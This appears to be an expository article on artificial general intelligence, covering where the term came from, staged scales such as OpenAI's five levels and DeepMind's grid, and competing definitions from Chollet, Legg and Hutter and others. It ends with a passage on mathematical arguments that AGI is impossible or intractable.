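# Artificial general intelligence as a future stage of AI: definitions, obstacles and expert forecasts

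## What AGI means and how it came to be seen as a stage after narrow AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is competent only in the task or domain its engineers built it for. For most of the field's history, nearly every working system was narrow and AGI was a hope, so people came to speak of AGI as the stage that would follow. IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, updated in July 2026, still calls it a hypothetical stage. Some in the industry now disagree, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one defines "general" and "stage".

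### Narrow and general

A chess engine is the standard example of narrow AI. Stockfish, a free program that beats every human player, searches through possible continuations of a game and scores the positions they lead to. This doesn't help it play checkers or fill in a tax return. An email spam filter is a simpler example. It learns which words and senders predict junk from messages that people have marked as junk, and it sorts new mail accordingly, but it can't answer the mail. A general system would carry skills from one domain to another, as people do. A bookkeeper who has learned to spot an inconsistent invoice can apply the same habits to a contract and learn a new accounting program from its manual.

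Generality is separate from level of ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, which were general but barely articulate. They would attempt a poem, a recipe or a proof, and do most of them badly. People often confuse generality with ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now speak of AGI really mean superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) or consciousness. Neither a brilliant result in mathematics nor a blunder on an easy puzzle shows by itself whether a system is general or narrow.

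### Where the term came from

John McCarthy and the other founders of the field, who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, wanted machines with the full range of human intelligence. But people soon used the founders' term, "artificial intelligence", for much narrower systems. By about 2000, it could mean a chess program, a spam filter or the voice guide in a shopping mall, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI.

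The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which hardly anyone noticed. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that molecular manufacturing and AGI could together set off an arms race that no side could safely stay out of. He defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reproduces this definition.

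A few years later the term appeared again, independently. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities and could not settle on a title. Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), dates it to 2001. The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). "Strong AI" was another option, but it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair to a program like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion. Philosophers were also already using it for John Searle's question of whether a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Shane Legg, who had once worked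 for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. He had a reservation about the word "general", because no real intelligence is totally general and every system is better at some kinds of problems than at others. On that view generality is a matter of degree, and there may be no exact point at which a system becomes general.

Companies then adopted AGI as a goal. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, and OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft for some years provided that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. In April 2026 the two companies replaced that condition with fixed dates.

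### AGI as a stage

The simplest picture has three steps: narrow AI, then AGI, then superintelligence. The researchers around Goertzel expected machines to pass through AGI without stopping. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Several groups have since proposed scales with more steps, and they disagree about what the steps measure.

OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels in ascending order as chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid in invention; and organizations, which do the work of a whole organization. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, adds that a reasoner should match a person with a doctorate, that an agent should be able to act for a user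 over several days, and that OpenAI placed itself at the first level, close to the second. The scale ranks systems by the kind of work they do, but it doesn't specify how many subjects a reasoner must reason about, and none of its levels is called AGI. Axios described them as levels of AGI and PYMNTS as steps toward it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was supposed to be on the scale, given that building it was the company's stated mission.

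Google DeepMind's scheme, which Morris and colleagues published in November 2023, is a grid that separates breadth from ability. The rows grade performance, mostly by comparison with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. The two columns are "narrow" and "general".

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
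|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowd work done by people online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | toxicity detectors, Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
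| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | none (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The language models of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but fell short of it in mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" best matched what most earlier writers had meant by the term, and placed OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso. Two people can therefore agree on what a system can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI, because they set the threshold at different levels.

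The grid's columns, which cover generality, are weaker than its rows, which cover performance. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks make up "most" or what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed at a very high percentage, probably below 100. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that the grid treats it as all or nothing. Under the grid, a system that outdid every human at two fifths of all cognitive tasks and stayed at the unskilled level on the rest would be "Emerging AGI", in the same cell as the ChatGPT of 2023. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with making generality explicit, but points out that no set procedure governs how its levels or tests may change, and that the laboratory that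 wrote it also builds the systems it would rate.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, May 2026), an independent monograph, proposes a stage between narrow and general AI. It distinguishes narrow, automated, adaptive and general systems by how much human tuning they need, measured in hyperparameters, the settings an engineer has to choose because the system does not work them out from the data. An adaptive system would do well across many tasks with no hyperparameters to adjust for each one. Kriuk's index of adaptiveness is α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ, where h is the number of settings people must choose per task, h_max is the number for a rival that specialists tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the rival's. A system that needs 5 settings where the rival needs 50, and performs 95% as well, scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. In Kriuk's view, making models larger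 has helped them cover many tasks but given them very little ability to reconfigure themselves, and no fully adaptive system exists yet.

The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and how it counts hyperparameters is open to question. Kriuk treats the choice of a prompt as a hyperparameter, but a new employee needs a briefing too, and nobody concludes that the employee lacks general intelligence. Kriuk also accepts learning from examples in a prompt as one way for a system to reconfigure itself, and today's language models already learn this way. Still, Kriuk makes the useful observation that a system that seems to run by itself often has a team retraining and adjusting it.

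*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from June, describes intelligence as a continuum rather than a series of steps. A system's place on it is, in principle, its average performance over all tasks that a computer could pose. AGI is the region around the median human, and superintelligence lies far above it, at the level of outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. By this measure OpenAI's fifth level, an AI that does the work of an organization, is well past AGI. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", and they conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks when it qualifies. If so, there will be no period in which machines are simply as able as people, and the middle stage of the three-step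 picture will be more a threshold that somebody has to define than a lasting stage.

### How today's models are made

A large language model is a very long calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, pretraining, a program feeds the model passages from books, code and web pages, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The program then checks which word came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It does this trillions of times. The task is narrow, but Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that it is special because predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

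A second phase relies heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers set problems, and the model makes many attempts at each. A checker scores every attempt, for instance by running the code the model wrote or by comparing its final answer with the known one. Where no such check exists, another model trained on people's preferences can score the attempts. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of recent models' skill at working through problems in many steps comes from this phase.

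After training, a company normally releases a model with its weights frozen, so conversations with users don't change them, and they stay the same until the company trains a new version. What a user tells the model goes into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Within that window, the model can follow a rule given a minute earlier or learn an invented notation from two examples. This is lost when the session ends, unless the software around the model (the harness) has saved notes to add to the next session. The harness also turns a model into an agent. The model writes out an action, such as a web search or a command, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

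Systems of this kind don't fit neatly into either category, narrow or general. They began with a single narrow task, though they now translate, write software and prove theorems. Their breadth places them with the general systems, as Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023. But by the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, an AGI must learn to solve problems it "didn't know about" when it was created, and a model with frozen weights learns only inside its context window. Many spam filters do better on this point because they keep updating each time a user marks a message as junk.

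Kriuk calls the result "broader narrow intelligence", meaning that the same kind of fixed system now covers more tasks. Whether that description is fair depends on how a model handles a task unlike anything in its training. If it succeeds, it might have combined skills in a new way, or it might have seen something similar before. Because the training data includes much of the internet, an outsider can seldom tell which. New theorems are harder to attribute to similar training examples. Genewein and colleagues mention the proof, by OpenAI's agents, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, which no training text contained. The proof is strong evidence of invention in mathematics, where a computer can check every attempt, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can check in this way.

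There is also some doubt about whether to classify the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues recommend rating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward result that a model's intelligence then depends on the software and tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Either way, they expect the ratings to be far above the human level in some abilities and below it in others.

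### The obstacles usually cited

People who place AGI in the future usually have some of six obstacles in mind. The first is learning after training, since a model with frozen weights does not build up experience on the job as a new employee does. The second is that models need far more data than a person ever sees. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn better from it. The third is unfamiliar situations, where performance may drop because the problem no longer resembles the training data. The fourth is causal and physical understanding, since critics doubt that a model can learn mainly from text what makes things happen or how objects behave when pushed. The fifth is reliability over long tasks, partly because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of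 the time will finish a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never catches one. The sixth is the computing power, data, energy and money needed for each further improvement.

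## Definitions of AGI that could be checked

Each of these obstacles matters only if AGI requires the ability it blocks. Forgetting each job when it ends would be a serious fault in a system meant to replace a human worker, but it may not matter if AGI only means being able to learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples. The evidence on an obstacle therefore can't be weighed without first choosing a definition, preferably one that can be checked. The main definitions differ on whether to test what a system can already do or how well it learns, and on whether human performance should be the standard.

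### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Checking this would require a list of the work people do for pay, a weight for each item, and a test of the system against people on each. The charter contains none of these, and the choices make a large difference. If the weights are based on wages, a system that outperforms lawyers, programmers and financial analysts has gone a long way toward meeting the definition, whereas cleaners, cooks and drivers count for much more if the weights are based on the number of workers. The date of the list also matters, because machines now do much of what people did for a living in 1800, when most people farmed, and people have since moved on to other work.

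"Outperform humans" is just as open to interpretation. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a randomly chosen person, or an average of everybody. The charter also sets no condition on cost. A system that did everything better than people but cost ten times their wages would satisfy its wording, though few employers would want it. Some surveys of experts address this by asking about machines that work both better and more cheaply than people.

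On a plain reading, economically valuable work includes roofing and nursing, so a system without a body would struggle to do "most" of it. But many people leave physical work out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Google's definition, which Fletcher and Khan quote, covers only "most cognitive tasks".

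Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a variant that is easier to check, the Economic Turing Test. An AI does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. When AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI" has arrived, a term Mann prefers to AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft had a threshold that was even easier to check. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, OpenAI could not declare AGI until its technology had generated $100 billion in profit. An accountant could verify that, but a narrow product could also reach it if it were popular enough. OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles gives AGI less prominence than its charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

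Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an economic test in 2005, before OpenAI existed. His "employment test" would replace the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in typed conversation. As quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, it would measure progress by the fraction of people's ordinary jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson specified several things that OpenAI left open. He suggested taking the jobs from an existing American list of job classifications, and "acceptably" is a lower and clearer standard than "better than humans". Physical work counts, since the examples in his lecture slides include a housekeeping cleaner and a roofer's helper as well as a computer programmer.

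The fraction alone doesn't distinguish a general system from a large collection of narrow ones, because a thousand programs, each built for a single job, would together score as well as one program that could do all thousand. Nilsson therefore wanted general-purpose, "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) adopted this as a pragmatic goal for AGI research. To check whether a system met it, an examiner would have to teach that system many jobs and see how well it did them, which is partly a test of learning.

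The coffee test involves a much smaller task. In a 2007 interview with *PC World*, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and others turned the prediction into a test, as MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts. The robot would have to recognize the coffee machine, work out what its buttons do and find the coffee in a cabinet. Anyone can judge the result, which is not true of the charter's definition. But a paralyzed person would fail the test despite having general intelligence. A company could also train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it passed almost anywhere, even if it could do nothing else. Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree, is harder to prepare for in this way because a degree covers so many subjects.

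### Learning efficiency

The coffee robot illustrates an objection to every test of performance. Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can "buy" skill at any task they know in advance, by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2 with only 16 of its more than 100 characters, beat top players after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

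Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", which means roughly how much skill a system gains at new tasks for the information it has to work with. The definition takes account of three quantities, and all of them refer to the shortest program that would solve a given task well enough:

- **Priors** are the share of that program's information that the system already contains before it starts on the task.
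- **Experience** is the share it receives through practice, counting only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the share that would still be missing if one had both the system's starting state and the simplest program that gets every practice example right.

Chollet explains generalization difficulty with points on a line. During training, the system learns that the point −0.75 has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true above zero", but this rule mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labeled it correctly. If the simplest rule for the training examples also works on new ones, the generalization difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's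 measured intelligence.

Each task then contributes, schematically:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over all the tasks in the scope. Suppose the shortest adequate program for a task is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 200 of those bits, gets 300 from practice and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.4. Leaving skill and value aside, it scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. A second learner reaches the same skill, but its developers built in 700 of the bits. It needs 100 from practice, and its generalization difficulty is 0.2 because it had less left to work out. It scores 0.2 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.25.

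ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize runs the grid puzzles that Chollet designed to test such learning. To check whether a system meets the definition, researchers could give people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks and measure how much practice each needs to reach a fixed level of skill.

Comparing learning efficiency is fair only if both sides start with similar knowledge. Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are sufficiently alike. A language model trained on much of the public web starts with very different knowledge from a person, so the comparison people most want is one of the hardest to make fairly. Learning efficiency also may not be the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion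 in question-and-answer form, treats it as one manifestation of intelligence but not as all that people mean by the word, and Chollet never presented it as the one true definition.

### A score over every possible environment

Chollet's measure needs a scope of tasks, and for AGI the scope is what people do. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI a few years earlier, wanted a measure that did not refer to people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

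Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- **μ** is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward that the agent may receive next. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or a job, provided that rewards express the goal.
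- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. It halves with each additional bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
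- **Υ(π)**, the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins favor heads, an agent that keeps count will notice, change its guess and collect more reward. Deep Blue would do very well at chess and badly in almost every other environment. It would score below a very simple program that only records which actions have earned rewards, since that program can use regularities in many environments.

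The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to gain, on average, from preferring the simple answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the connection between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. The objection matters in practice because, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, the shortest programs contribute by far the most to the sum, so much of an agent's score comes from environments far simpler than any office.

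Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program as a description of it. Some of those programs will still be running however long one waits, and no general method can determine which of them will eventually stop. The score also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggest an approximation in which a tester generates random programs, uses them as environments, and weights the agent's result in each by the program's length. The score still depends somewhat on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another, and this can change which of two agents scores higher.

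Another drawback of the formula as a definition of AGI is that it has no threshold. Human performance can't serve as one, because nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter thought a person's score might not be very high compared with those of some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses. They also deliberately ignored how much computation an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

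### Is human ability general?

If much of the brain is specialized, human ability is an odd standard for generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, conclude that the field should give up AGI as its goal. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write, so in their view he is good at chess only by comparison with other people. Humans can't echolocate as bats do. We find walking easy because our ancestors depended on it, and we think of ourselves as general because we don't notice the tasks we could never attempt. In an interview with Scientific American, the psychologist Alison Gopnik also denied that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. Gopnik argues that different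 abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they find that existing ones fall short. Legg and Hutter's isn't feasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Chollet's isn't consistent, because it uses the word "general" for the limited range of human abilities. They make the same objection to a psychometric definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult. OpenAI's isn't assessable, because testing performance at most valuable work would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at anything humans can do and to perform useful tasks outside the human range.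 They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. They expect specialized systems to do best, and think different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered this point in December 2025, accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited amounts of all three, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is a fair answer to Hassabis, but someone can defend human ability as the standard for AGI without claiming that people could learn anything computable.

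Chollet had acknowledged these human limits in 2019. People are quick to find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a crude rule of thumb. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but not in four. Chollet concluded that generality always has a scope. We speak of general physical fitness, for example, even though a fit person who can run, swim and climb could not survive on the surface of Venus. He also argued that the range of human tasks is the only scope we currently know how to assess meaningfully. If one accepts this, the charge of inconsistency is mostly a dispute about the word "general".

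The case for specialists also has weaknesses. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method does better than any other on average over every possible problem. That average gives equal weight to all problems, including a vast number with no pattern to learn. Chollet points out that the problems we meet in our universe are not like that, so the theorem leaves room for a system that is good at everything people care about. Goldfeder and colleagues also observe that some large models send each query to a specialized part of the network, but such a model is still a single general system to the person using it.

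SAI has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in AGI. Certifying a system as SAI would require showing that it can learn to outperform people at any task they do, and that list of tasks is at least as long as the one OpenAI's definition requires. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined and don't specify how fast a system must learn to qualify. Speed of learning is useful to measure, but as they acknowledge, Chollet had already proposed something close to it. Some theorists reject humans as the standard for other reasons and offer proofs that no absolute definition of AGI is possible. Chollet could accept that conclusion, since he never wanted an absolute definition.

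### One system, several verdicts

The table shows which weaknesses of a hypothetical system would count against it under each definition. The system writes software better than most professionals, but it forgets each job when it ends, costs more than a human worker and can't handle physical objects.

| Definition | Forgetting | High cost | No physical ability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | counts in jobs that build on earlier ones | does not count | counts on a plain reading | not AGI |
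| Employment test | counts in jobs that build on earlier ones | does not count | counts | one job at most |
| Coffee test | does not count | does not count | decisive | fails |
| Learning efficiency | does not count in the basic version | does not count | depends on the scope | undecided |
| Universal intelligence | counts only within a single long task | does not count | does not count | a score, with no pass mark |
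| SAI | counts, because relearning takes time | not part of the definition | decisive | not SAI |

A system that was good only at software would fall far short of the charter's definition. If it were equally good at all other desk work, the result would depend on how each kind of work was weighted, and the system might pass if the weights followed wages. Forgetting earlier work would still hurt it in many jobs. A programmer who has looked after a payroll system for two years knows why its strange parts are there, while this system would have to find out again each time. Mann's test gives an odd result because the employer sees only the salary and not what the system costs to run. A company willing to lose money could get the system hired as a programmer, though its forgetting would show when someone asked about the previous week's project.

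The system's skill at software doesn't show whether it learns efficiently. To judge that, one would have to know how much about programming its developers had put into it, and then see how quickly it learned tasks that were new to both it and them. Its forgetting doesn't count against it, because Chollet, for simplicity, wrote his formula for a system that starts afresh on each new task. *PotARCin* (2026), a study that uses Chollet's puzzles, likewise takes "skill acquisition" to mean working out a rule from a few examples within one task, not learning over months. Anyone who thinks an intelligent worker must improve with experience will find this too lenient. Chollet notes that the formula could easily be extended to lifelong learning. The system would then score lower, because it would need the same practice again for every similar job.

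A system that could only write software would probably have low universal intelligence, for the same reason Deep Blue does. It would score higher if it could also spot patterns in unfamiliar environments, and its lack of hands wouldn't matter, because agent and environment exchange only symbols. Goldfeder and colleagues might well welcome it as a specialist, but it can't be SAI while there are physical tasks it can never learn. Cutting its price below a programmer's wage wouldn't change its score or make it SAI, although employers would notice that improvement first.

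## Theoretical arguments that AGI is impossible or out of reach

Critics have used mathematics and philosophy to argue that AGI is impossible, or that nobody could build it in a feasible amount of time. Some argue that no computer could do what people do. Others accept that a suitable program may exist but argue that finding it would take impossibly long. A few accept that a machine could behave exactly like a person but deny that it would understand anything. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted prominent doubts about language models along these lines and found that a surprisingly large number are about learning. Critics with these doubts accept, or could accept, that a program might have the relevant ability, but doubt that a model could learn it from a feasible amount of data.

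### No free lunch

The broadest argument about learning relies on the no free lunch theorem, the result about averages that Goldfeder and colleagues use to argue for specialized systems. David Wolpert's 1996 version concerns cases that a learner has not seen.

Suppose a program has studied a hundred mushrooms, each labeled "edible" or "poisonous", and must now label two more. The table shows how many labels the program gets right for each of the four possibilities for the new pair.

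| The program's answers | Both edible | Only the first edible | Only the second edible | Neither edible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible, edible | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| edible, poisonous | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| poisonous, edible | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| poisonous, poisonous | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row averages one correct answer out of two, whether the program studied the hundred mushrooms carefully, ignored them, or deliberately answered the opposite of what they suggested. The theorem's result depends on giving the four possibilities equal weight whatever the first hundred mushrooms were like. That amounts to assuming that experience is no guide to new cases, which nobody believes about real mushrooms.

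Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this reply precise by measuring how far data can be compressed, using the same shortest-program length that appears in the formula for universal intelligence. If labels are random, at most one set in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the set itself. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets by far more than random labels would allow. They also took networks designed for photographs and trained them on tables of unrelated data, such as airline delays, rearranged as images. The networks provably did well on unseen cases. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems share much simple structure and that neural networks are biased toward it, so one learner can handle many of them.

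In another version of the theorem, which doesn't depend on averaging, every learner does badly at some task where another learner succeeds. So no system will be the best at everything, and every learner needs some built-in assumptions about the world. But people are learners too, so the theorem also applies to them.

### The intractability of learning human behavior

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof for their conclusion that a learner might be suited to the real world and still need an impossibly long time to learn to act like a person.

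They grant their opponents a great deal. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them, with no errors in the data. She may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet, provided that the finished program fits in her computer's memory. The standard it has to reach is very low:

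Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A is the program, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors people might show in that situation. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a random choice would be human-like 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). Here n is the length of the situation's description in bits, and the margin may shrink as n increases, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Her method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't become negligible.

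The Ingenia Theorem, as van Rooij and colleagues call their result, is that even this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. For example, if a method takes 2^n steps, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years to handle a description of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. A solver receives sample inputs with yes/no labels and is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to decide which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia did have a fast learning method. The solver could give it these samples as if the inputs were situations and the labels were behaviors, test the resulting program on fresh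 samples, repeat this several times and keep the best result. If the best program beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and otherwise they would not. The solver would then have a fast solution to a problem that has none, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but differs from people in a vast number of situations when tested rigorously. They think the same holds for whole capacities such as language or reasoning. They also think that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because fitting the pieces together would be intractable too.

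Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in the step where the solver supplies its samples. Those samples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, even one unrelated to people. A method that learns well from human behavior might fail on them and so be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method must learn from every such source, and then it shows that some data that looks learnable can't be learned efficiently. Computer scientists had known this since the 1980s. A standard example is the output of a cryptographic scrambling function.

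Guerzhoy substitutes image recognition for human behavior to show that the argument must be flawed. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labeled collection, although neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Human behavior, like photographs, has a great deal of structure. For instance, someone playing chess nearly always makes a legal move.

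Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behavior, which nobody has. It might instead identify some part of human behavior that is unlearnable, but the obvious candidates are uninteresting. For example, no machine could learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but people wouldn't consider it less intelligent for that reason. A proof would also have to allow for learning methods whose built-in biases happen to suit human data. These objections don't show that learning to behave like a person is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is.

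Even a repaired theorem would depend on assumptions about computational difficulty, such as P ≠ NP, which Guerzhoy's 2026 paper describes as widely believed but unproven. P ≠ NP means, roughly, that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but that no method can find quickly. The same paper points out that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process could do this in a feasible time, our existence would be an astronomically unlikely accident. This is a good reply to the claim that no process could feasibly produce human-level intelligence, but it doesn't help much with forecasting, since evolution took billions of years and happened across a whole planet.

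The theorem also concerns imitation, whereas most definitions of AGI ask for results. Stockfish's moves are often unlike a person's, and it wins anyway.

### Complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, while human intelligence comes from a complex system: a living person in a natural and social environment. They contend that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no computer can reproduce what these systems do.

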